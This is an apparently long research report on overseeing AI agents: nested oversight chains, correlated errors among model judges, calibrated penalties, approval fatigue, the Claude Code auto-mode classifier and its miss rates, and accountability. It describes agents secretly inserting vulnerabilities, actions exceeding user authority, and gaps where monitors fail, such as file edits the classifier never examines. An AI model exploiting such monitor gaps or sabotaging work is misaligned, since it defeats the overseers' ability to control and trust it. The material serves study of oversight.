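A company does not have to set its weakest trusted model against the strongest system. It can use that model to check a slightly stronger one, then use the stronger one as the next overseer, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every check has to succeed, because a bad model that passes becomes the overseer of the next. If check $j$ succeeds with probability $p_j$ and the checks are independent, the whole chain of $n$ steps succeeds with probability

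$$P(n) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

More levels make each check easier, since the two models are closer in ability, but every level adds another chance to fail.

Let $G$ be the general gap between the first overseer and the final system, and let $D$ be the domain gap, the difference in their ratings at the task. Suppose both slopes are 1, so that a general point is worth one task point on either side. With $n$ equal steps, each system leads its overseer by $G/n$ points through greater ability. The task itself may also favour one side. Between an overseer and a system of equal general ability, the system's lead is $D - G$, which is negative if the task favours the overseer. The rating gap at every step is therefore $D - G + G/n$, and the product becomes a power:

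$$P(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(D - G + G/n)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

If the general gap is 400 points and the domain gap is also 400, the task favors neither side, meaning two models of equal ability would each win half the time. If the domain gap is instead 0, the overseer has a 400-point advantage over a system of equal ability.

| Steps | Even task ($D=400$): each check | Even task: whole chain | Task favouring the overseer ($D=0$): each check | Task favouring the overseer: whole chain |
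|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 24.0% | 5.8% | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 31.7% | 3.2% | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 36.0% | 1.7% | 85% | 52% |

On the even task, a second level raises the chance of passing each check from 9.1 to 24.0 per cent, but two such checks in a row succeed only 5.8 per cent of the time. Some algebra shows that this isn't peculiar to the numbers chosen. Let $x = 10^{G/400}$ and $c = 10^{(D-G)/400}$. Then

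$$P(1) = \frac{1}{1 + cx}, \qquad P(n) = \frac{1}{\left(1 + c\,x^{1/n}\right)^n}$$

Expanding the denominator of $P(n)$ gives $1 + c^n x$ plus other positive terms. If the task is even or favours the overseen system, $c$ is at least 1, so $c^n x$ is at least $cx$ and the denominator is larger than for a single step. Extra levels then always reduce the chance of success. Engels and colleagues proved this for the even task and for tasks that are extremely hard for the overseer, and their numerical results showed the same pattern for tasks in between.

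If the task favours the overseer, $c$ is below 1 and extra levels can help. In the example, adding a second level raises the chain's success rate from 50 to 58 per cent because each check is much more likely to succeed. Adding more levels eventually stops helping, because the overseer's advantage never exceeds 400 points, however small the steps become. No single check therefore succeeds more than about 91 per cent of the time, and a long enough chain will probably fail. If the slopes are unequal, the balance can change along the chain. In backdoor code, where attackers gain more from general ability than inspectors do, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps and one step is best for larger gaps.

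The same arithmetic applies if a company repeats the whole process for every new generation of models. Engels and colleagues propose a "control half-life", the time until the chance of having had no failure falls to half. That takes between six and seven repetitions if the chance of failure is 10 per cent each time, and about one at the failure rate estimated for debate.

### Testing the assumptions

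The product rule assumes that the outcome of one check does not affect the next. If both checks depend on the same weaknesses, the rule can be too pessimistic: two checks that each succeed 76 per cent of the time could succeed together in up to 76 per cent of cases, compared with 58 per cent if they are independent. The rule can also be too optimistic, because a model that passes its own check may still transmit a small flaw to its successor. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) reports a similar build-up in training, in which a safe model became more misaligned from round to round as it was repeatedly trained on its own safe outputs with an added harmless cue. No overseer checked the models between rounds, so the experiment is only an analogy for nested oversight, but similar small flaws could pass one check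 after another.

Using a single number for ability is also questionable. Elo ratings imply that every opponent should find a stronger player harder to beat than a weaker one. In data from the strategy game StarCraft II, the best predictive model in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) estimated that more than 70 per cent of player triplets break this rule. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) notes a similar criticism of Elo rankings for language models. However, *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) finds that Elo often predicts results well from sparse data, even though it may not rank the players correctly. That gives some support to the ratings for the models tested, but less to a forecast about a new model with different strengths.

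The 400-point figures are forecasts. Engels and colleagues ran most of their experiments between February and April 2025. Their models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no pair was more than 274 points apart. In backdoor code, even the strongest attackers did not significantly exceed a 50 per cent success rate against the weakest inspectors. The 10 per cent estimate for oversight therefore depends on the fitted lines continuing well beyond the data. Models have since been rated above 1377. Arena, the leaderboard's successor, lists Claude Fable 5 at 1506, though the two scales may not be strictly comparable.

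The games are also simpler than real attacks. The backdoors only had to pass automated tests and were often obvious to humans, and the models were prompted to behave deceptively. Engels and colleagues wanted to move towards a numerical standard like the one for nuclear reactors, where the American target is less than one case of core damage in 10,000 reactor-years. Their results are better evidence for how the outcome depends on the task than for any particular failure rate. AI control, which aims to keep a system safe even if it tries to subvert its overseers, has not reached such a standard either. Bodkin and colleagues report that nobody has demonstrated a safety case showing that control techniques are sufficient for deploying a powerful and possibly misaligned system.

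### Overseers that share blind spots

A company can also put several overseers on the same level and let them vote. The benefit depends on whether they make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this called CAPA, which compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their mistakes were independent:

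$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 82 per cent of the questions ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). If they actually agree on 91 per cent, the measure is 0.5, halfway between independent mistakes and identical answers. The full version also distinguishes between different wrong answers and accounts for each model's confidence.

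Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test, at 51 per cent against 41 per cent. The preference for similar models remained after they controlled for accuracy. Their measure of similarity relies on multiple-choice questions, and they did not show that similarity causes the higher scores.

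Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with one third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. When a model judges another that made the same mistake, it marks the mistake as correct.

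These shared mistakes reduce the value of a panel. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, the panel carries about as much information as

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, no panel of any size could be worth more than about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for its best member and about 94 per cent predicted for independent judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independence would predict less than one. Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be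 cases where reasonable readers disagree. The shortfall also appeared on two other language datasets, where it was 14.0 and 7.6 points. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of it.

The problem persists in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. A panel of six frontier models and five smaller open ones was worth 3.8.

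However, more independent judges do not always give better verdicts. Hossain and colleagues state that mixed panels had the highest majority-vote accuracy of the combinations they tested. Their detailed results support this on a safety dataset, where the mixed panel scored 71.3 per cent and the three frontier models scored 68.0 per cent. On the general dataset, the three frontier models did better, scoring 93.3 per cent against the mixed panel's 91.5. The five smaller judges added new information but were wrong more often. For a company choosing overseers, a test on examples with known answers is a better guide than the number of providers on the panel.

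### Calibrated Collective Oversight

One alternative to counting votes is to adjust how cautious the agent is according to how often it causes harm. Overman and Bayati, in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, call their version Calibrated Collective Oversight. In each situation $s$, the agent rates its possible actions $a$ by how useful they seem, $U(s,a)$. One of the options is a safe baseline action $a_0$, such as doing nothing. Several overseers, which can be much weaker than the agent, score every option. An action's penalty is the total amount by which its scores differ from those of the baseline:

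$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \left| q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0) \right|$$

The system then chooses the action with the highest value of $U(s,a) - \lambda\,\Delta(s,a)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reporting agent can email its report to a client, which it rates at 0.9, or save a draft, the baseline, which it rates at 0.2. Three overseers' scores for the two actions differ by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, so the penalty for emailing is 1.4. If $\lambda$ is 0.4, the email's value is $0.9 - 0.56 = 0.34$, which is higher than the draft's 0.2, so the agent sends it. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, the email's value is 0.06 and the agent saves the draft.

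After each decision, someone reports a loss $\ell_t$. In the simplest case this is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The system then updates the penalty strength:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target violation rate and $\eta$ is the step size. With a target of 10 per cent and a step size of 0.3, a violation raises $\lambda$ by 0.27 and a safe decision lowers it by 0.03. Nine safe decisions offset one violation, which matches the target rate of one violation in ten decisions. If violations are more frequent, $\lambda$ rises until the agent becomes more cautious.

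The guarantee is an upper limit on the average loss after $T$ decisions:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \ell_t \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T}$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting strength and $\bar\lambda$ is the strength at which the agent always chooses the baseline. If $\bar\lambda$ were 3, $\lambda_0$ were 0 and the step size were 0.3, the extra term would be 11 divided by the number of decisions, or 3.7 percentage points after 300. The limit holds even if an adversary picks the situations. It requires that the baseline never causes a loss, that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from the baseline, and that someone observes the loss after each decision. It doesn't require the overseers to make independent mistakes. If they fail to notice what is wrong with harmful actions, the system needs a stronger penalty and may give up more useful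 work.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 software repairs. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each, and half the time it had secret instructions to put a vulnerability in the most thorough one. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each patch in ten calls, each with access to only four other files from the project. With a target violation rate of 10 per cent, the system chose a vulnerable patch in 9.7 per cent of cases. In a text-based game with moral choices, the same target led to a violation rate of 10.9 per cent, a small overshoot that the limit allows in a short run.

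Hitting the target rate does not show that the overseers are good at spotting vulnerabilities. Always choosing the baseline patch solved 12.0 per cent of the software problems and produced no vulnerabilities, while always choosing the most thorough patch solved 29.0 per cent but produced vulnerabilities in 55.0 per cent of cases. Picking the thorough patch at random about 18 per cent of the time would be expected to match Calibrated Collective Oversight's vulnerability rate of 9.7 per cent and solve 15.0 per cent of the problems. Calibrated Collective Oversight solved 15.3 per cent, or about one more problem in 300. Its advantage over the random policy is that it does not require knowing the sabotage rate beforehand. When Overman and Bayati raised that rate from 20 to 80 per cent partway through a run, the method stayed within about 2 points of its target, while a majority vote with an adjustable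 threshold went well above it.

The main obstacle to using the method in practice is that losses must be observed. The researchers knew which patches were vulnerable because they had arranged the sabotage. Delayed reports and random errors that average out do little damage to the guarantee, but missed violations are more serious. If a company discovers only half of its agent's violations, the system can hold the observed rate at 10 per cent while the true rate is 20 per cent. A language model that reports the losses may miss the same violations as the overseers.

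A target for the average rate also offers little protection against a single disaster. Overman and Bayati acknowledge the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and say it should complement monitoring of individual actions. In the case of the leaked deal, the system would become more cautious only after the agent had sent the email.

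## Human approval of agent actions and the automated review replacing it

AI agents commonly ask their users for permission before they act, and such a check could have stopped the leaked email from leaving the company. The check works only if someone reads each request carefully, and an agent can keep producing requests for much longer than a person can stay attentive.

### The oversight gap

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, offer a vocabulary for this shortage. An organisation has oversight of a process to the extent that it understands the process and exercises informed control over it. Oversight demand is the amount of oversight that the process needs. Oversight capacity is the organisation's ability to supply it, including expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. The oversight gap compares demand with the oversight that people actually achieve:

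$$\text{oversight gap} = \text{oversight demand} - \text{oversight achieved}$$

The formula leaves out capacity because an organisation may not use all the capacity it has, whether to save money or through negligence. Suppose a finance department's agents make 400 requests a day that deserve proper scrutiny. The staff have time to examine 150 but examine only 60, so the gap is 340 requests. More staff or better tools could cover 250 of those. The other 90 are requests that staff had time to read but clicked through.

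Chan and colleagues think automating AI research could widen or narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously in a way that employees would not accept. Agents also free researchers from routine work, although researchers may use the time to produce more. But agents generate more work to review, companies may employ fewer people to review it, and the people who remain may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Chan and colleagues propose ways to measure these changes but do not estimate how large the gap is now.

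The open-source projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied suggest that reviewers can keep approving changes while examining them less closely. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor increased the amount of code they submitted by 183 per cent. About 80 per cent of changes without detectable AI use still received a formal review from another person, much as before. But reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines fell to 46 per cent of their earlier rate on these changes, and to 36 per cent on changes with signs of AI use. Reviewers may have commented less because the code needed less correction, so the figures are only indirect evidence of declining attention.

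### Automation bias, approval fatigue and lost skill

Reviewers can fail even when they have enough time. Automation bias can affect the first request of the day, while approval fatigue builds up over many requests until reviewers stop paying close attention to what they approve.

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As a system takes over routine work, its operators gradually lose practice and lose track of what it is doing, but they must still step in for the rare failures, which demand the most skill. A more reliable agent can therefore be harder to supervise. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer gets little practice at recognizing harmful requests.

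Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that a user who delegates a task wants it finished, but must also judge each step as an expert would, remember the plan and anticipate side effects. Because the agent does the work, the user gets less practice at gathering evidence and noticing anomalies, and so becomes a worse judge of the next request. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model, approvals from tired users who accept any fluent explanation will train it to write fluent explanations.

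This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation or from people using chatbots to write essays. Bodkin and colleagues cite a more direct test, in which Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned developers to learn a programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging. That supports the claim that AI use can stop people from acquiring skills, but it doesn't show that experts lose skills they already have. Nobody has yet observed the feedback loop in training.

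The slogan also conflates handing over work with reviewing it. The skill loss that Mitchell and colleagues describe comes mainly from handing over the work, and a reviewer who still does some of it unaided might keep the necessary skills. Mitchell and colleagues rely on this possibility when they recommend regular practice without AI and rotation between assisted and unassisted tasks.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a changing plan. This difference may make adaptation harder, but we don't yet know whether people will manage it.

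### How people supervise agents in practice

In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). They found four forms of oversight work. Developers set limits before a task, for example by listing what the agent must never delete. They drafted plans with the agent and split large jobs into small ones. They sometimes watched the agent as it ran, and they reviewed the result. Most watched very little, partly because the tasks were small enough to check afterwards.

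Reviewing the result was difficult too. The developers hadn't written the code, so they understood it less well, and each correction could change other parts and force them to read everything again. They responded with four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed outputs and summaries for signs of trouble.
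- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know.

One participant had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although different models often make the same mistakes. One developer, however, read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked.

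Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations. A passing test is good evidence if it covers the behaviour that matters, and a plan is a good guide if the agent follows it. The interviews cannot show how often those conditions held or how many errors got through. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and nearly all used agents several times a week, so less experienced users may do worse.

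*The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a failure that checking the result would have missed. A computational biology laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The researchers discovered the error only when they examined the agent's steps.

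Reading every step is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about presidents' birthplaces. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. The laboratory's lead researcher had a quicker way to check another task, classifying the flies' leg movements. He plotted the positions of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they didn't, he knew that something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The plot could still look right when a programming error shifted every label by one video frame, so he also had to know which mistakes the check would miss.

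Passi and Singh conclude that people can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the system, have a usable view of its actions and have real control over it. A pause button alone provides none of these. Their findings fit those of the other two studies, but Samir Passi co-wrote all three, so the agreement is weaker support than agreement among three unconnected teams would be.

Anthropic published usage data for its coding agent, Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). According to Blockchain News, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent among people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to intervening when something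 looked wrong.

A higher rate of interruptions per turn need not mean closer supervision of each action. Someone who approves every action can refuse the next one without interrupting, while someone using automatic approval has to interrupt. An experienced user's turn may also contain more actions. The approval figures cover people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. The Greek Courier's reprint of the study includes Anthropic's caveat that manual approval was the default at the time. Part of the increase in automatic approval may therefore reflect people changing a setting they had never wanted.

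### A classifier at the gate

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) describes auto mode, an alternative to both manual approval and no approval in which a language model, the classifier, decides whether an action may proceed. Claude Code allows actions that only read information, and edits to files inside the current project, without review. Most other actions, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), go to the classifier. A quick first stage answers yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the action at greater length and makes the final decision.

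The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that they cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the tools' output, which might contain an attacker's instructions. In the quarterly-report case, a classifier of this kind would therefore receive the query to the deal database and the text of the email, but not the data that the query returned. It might block the email because the user never named an outside recipient, but it could not determine whether the forecast used information about the deal.

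When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions on individual and team plans would start in auto mode. The company reported that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests, up from the 93 per cent it had reported in March. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented, which suggests that they pay more attention to some decisions than to others. Users also started a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off.

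To compare people with the classifier, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a specially prepared environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89 per cent).

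The published counts allow a fuller comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent. Reviewers like these would therefore have improved on the classifier alone by about half a percentage point. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, but fatigue is a likely explanation.

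Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude Code. In the same announcement, it promotes auto mode as a way to run the agent for hours and says that customers who use it ship about 25 per cent more code changes. The design also partly favours the classifier. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer with access to a live database. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas real mistakes are often ambiguous. Anthropic published no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this comparison, although a reviewer can reach a high catch rate by refusing too much. The experiment is strong evidence that people working like the testers miss obvious dangers, but weaker evidence about how a careful engineer would review a few important changes.

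Anthropic's other evidence also has weaknesses. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In an outside test of hidden malicious instructions, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. With permission checks switched off, only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of that result.

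Anthropic has since made auto mode the starting mode on every plan, beginning with version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In a note added to its announcement on 22 October, Anthropic said that most other Claude apps would follow on individual and team plans.

### Why the reported miss rates differ

Published miss rates for the classifier range from under 6 to 81 per cent. The highest comes from a stress test by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

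| Test | Harmful actions | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March: generated attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, August: clearly dangerous commands | 1,053 | 11% |
| Anthropic, March: actions from employees' real sessions | 52 | 17% |
| University stress test: ambiguous requests | 142 | 81% |

The university researchers wrote 128 scenarios around four routine tasks, such as cleaning up old code branches or cancelling a job on a server. They varied how precisely the user named the target, how much the action could affect and how risky the setting was. The agent produced 253 actions, of which 142 went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode stopped 27 of those 142 and let 115 through.

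File edits explain part of this. The agent performed 93 of its 253 actions by editing project files, which the classifier never examines. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 misses were such edits. Anthropic exempts them because developers can inspect and reverse them through version control. The exemption is reasonable for source code that someone will review before release, but less so for a settings file that a running service reads. It remained in place after the stress test. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a comparison of approval systems, notes that version 2.1.288 of Claude Code still lets these edits skip the classifier.

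Even among the actions that reached it, the classifier missed 64 of 91 harmful ones (70.3 per cent). The ambiguity of the requests probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. Anthropic had already identified this weakness in March. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the PR's history. The university test consisted almost entirely of cases like this.

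The measured miss rate also depends on how the actions were labelled. Claude Opus decided which actions exceeded the user's authority, and people checked its decisions. A stricter reading of an ambiguous request labels more actions "harmful", which gives the classifier more to miss. The test was run before the improvements that Anthropic described in August. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier and Anthropic strengthened it, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. But Anthropic had seen many of the attacks, and they did not specifically target vague requests.

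Anthropic's 17 per cent is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly lie between about 9 and 30 per cent. The sample also left out actions that nobody noticed, since it contained only those that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later. A company whose users give short, vague instructions should expect more misses than one whose users state exactly what the agent may change, and neither can safely rely on a single figure from these tests.

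### A day of 10,000 actions

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions in a day, 10 of them harmful. The classifier catches 89 per cent of harmful actions, as in the August experiment, and wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless ones, as Anthropic measured on its employees' ordinary work in March. It then catches about nine harmful actions and raises 40 false alarms:

$$10 \times 0.89 = 8.9 \qquad 9{,}990 \times 0.004 \approx 40$$

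$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{8.9}{8.9 + 40} \approx 18\%$$

Harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones that fewer than one flag in five is correct, even though the classifier is right about nearly every action. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, about 2 per cent of flags would be correct. As agents improve and harmful actions become rarer, reviewers will see mostly false alarms, which recreates the conditions for approval fatigue.

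The catch rate and the false-alarm rate come from different tests, so the example shows only orders of magnitude. At the stress test's miss rate, the classifier would catch two of the 10. Reviewers as inattentive as the August testers would catch one or two, and would have to answer 10,000 requests to do it.

Anthropic's March figures also show that reducing interruptions let more harmful actions through. The quick first stage missed 6.6 per cent of harmful actions from real sessions but blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless ones. Adding the second stage raised the miss rate to 17 per cent and cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent. Over the same day, the second stage would remove about 800 false alarms and let through one more harmful action. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on what the action could do. A company might accept it for deleted test files but reject it for payments.

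When automated review mistakenly allows a harmful action, it doesn't flag it. If there is one such action among about 9,950 allowed actions, a random sample of 100 has about a 1 per cent chance of including it. An overseer would do better to sample actions according to how much damage they could do, starting with messages to outsiders, deletions and changes to permissions.

### What people still have to decide

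Someone has to decide what the classifier should protect. By default, auto mode trusts only the code repository the agent is working in, and users can add other services and rules. The finance department would have to specify which databases are confidential and who may receive their contents, because no classifier could infer from the agent's actions which clients are entitled to which forecasts.

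People also have to choose which actions always need their approval. Auto mode always blocks some transfers of data outside the organisation, so a user who wants to make one must leave the mode or run the command personally. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A law that requires human oversight may also require human review of other decisions.

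That leaves fewer requests, and a company can design them to make better use of reviewers' attention. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, that agents present related actions together, and that reviewers be kept separate from anyone who benefits from approval. Users often reject plans, which suggests that the planning stage is a good place for a person to step in, although these rejections may reflect taste as much as caution. Approving a plan also gives little protection if the agent then departs from it.

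A company can test its reviewers by planting known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. Anthropic used the same technique in its experiment with the testers. Repeating it with a company's own staff would measure how often the people who actually approve agent actions miss errors. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring can turn into workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to look for the planted errors rather than real ones.

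### Testing whether people understand the work

A reviewer can spot a planted command without understanding the project it belongs to. Bodkin and colleagues designed comprehension audits to test that understanding, mainly for laboratories that use AI to do AI research. Independent auditors select a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and study its code and records. They then call the people responsible, at short notice, to a meeting that resembles a thesis defence. The team may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or produce answers.

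For every important aspect of the work, at least one person must be able to explain what the team built, why it made its main choices and how the work could fail. Nobody has to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field understands. The auditors grade what people understood when they approved the work, and discount anything those people learned for the meeting. If the team fails, the laboratory must pause releases that depend on the work until the team can explain what it could not. Repeated failures suspend the unit's authority to release anything. Individuals face no disciplinary action, which reduces the incentive to cheat.

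Auditors can examine only a sample. If a fraction $f$ of all work would fail and auditors choose $n$ pieces at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

At a failure rate of 25 per cent, 17 random audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, while at 5 per cent the same chance requires 90. This assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only half, a laboratory with a failure rate of 25 per cent would need 35 audits. Random audits can therefore reveal a widespread loss of understanding but may miss one team that has lost track of a critical system, so Bodkin and colleagues also let auditors choose work that looks risky.

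The audits address a weakness in approval records, which show that someone clicked a button but not what that person knew. They would also give a company a reason to slow down before harm occurs. But understanding a system does not guarantee vigilance or correct work. An engineer who can explain the whole system might still approve a dangerous command at the end of a long session, and a team can understand its design thoroughly and still share a mistaken assumption.

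These audits require auditors with expertise equal to the team's and months of access to the company, which will limit how widely they are used. They may suit a few leading laboratories better than a finance department. The department could try a smaller version, in which someone asks the employee who approved last week's report where its figures came from and why each recipient was entitled to them. Nobody has yet tried the full procedure. Bodkin and colleagues regard wider use as a subject for research and propose starting with a pilot at a leading laboratory, in which a failed audit would not restrict development. The pilot could also test whether different auditors give the same team the same grade, which would be necessary before a failed audit could fairly halt a release.

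## Who must answer for an agent's action, and to whom

A comprehension audit could show whether anyone at the company can explain the leaked email, but it would not oblige them to explain it to the client whose deal leaked. Accountability depends on this kind of obligation, which political scientists and lawyers studied long before companies started using AI agents.

### Explaining conduct to a forum

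In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) wanted a test of whether European Union institutions are accountable. His definition requires an actor and a forum, which is a person or body to whom the actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Bovens includes consequences because without them the actor is only volunteering information. These consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them. In many countries, an ombudsman cannot punish an agency but can expose its failures, and parliament can then pressure the responsible minister.

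The forum can also be someone other than the principal, as when a court judges an official who does not work for it. This matters for AI agents because the people they harm have often never instructed them. The client did not use the reporting agent or ask for the report, so the client's power to demand an account has to come from a contract, a law or the threat of publicity.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws four questions from Bovens's definition: who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. These questions can have several answers for a single leak. The company's board may want to know why the agent could both read the deal database and email outsiders. The client may care more about what was leaked and who has it now.

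A log can show that the agent read the database and later sent the email, but it is not a justification for giving the agent both permissions. If the log stays on the company's server, the client also cannot question anyone about it. The agent may write an explanation and answer follow-up questions fluently, but it did not set its own permissions and cannot compensate the client. Even a full public report by the company would not meet Bovens's definition of accountability, because publication does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine the report and respond.

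In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) looked for these elements in 63 public sources on AI agents, including 46 research papers. Thirty-seven of the sources clearly showed records of the agent's actions. Only two clearly described how to recover from a wrong action, and only one described how someone could challenge it. Research papers have little reason to describe a complaints procedure, but the imbalance also appeared when Shi and DiFranzo accounted for the type of source. Because they chose public sources with plenty of technical detail, the figures do not show how many companies have such procedures in private.

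Shi and DiFranzo also point out that different people need different evidence. A developer may need the whole execution path. The client may need only the action that affected it, the authority behind that action, the name of the responsible organisation and a way to get the problem corrected. Handing over the full log could expose other clients' data and still leave this client with nobody to contact.

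### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were making it easier for harm to occur without anyone answering for it. She considered people blameworthy when their faulty actions caused the harm, and described four barriers that hide the cause or the fault, or separate blame from its consequences. In a 2022 paper, Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues revised these barriers for machine learning.

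**Many hands.** When many people contribute to a system, it is hard to tell whose contribution caused the harm. Nissenbaum had in mind large companies, separate programming teams, programs that depend on one another, and faulty hardware. Cooper and colleagues add the stages of machine learning, from choosing the data to monitoring the finished model, and the reuse of models that another company trained. In the quarterly-report case, at least four parties had a hand in the leak:

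| Party | Part in the leak | What it could have done | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the model that chose each step | Tested how the model handles confidential data | The deployer configured it badly |
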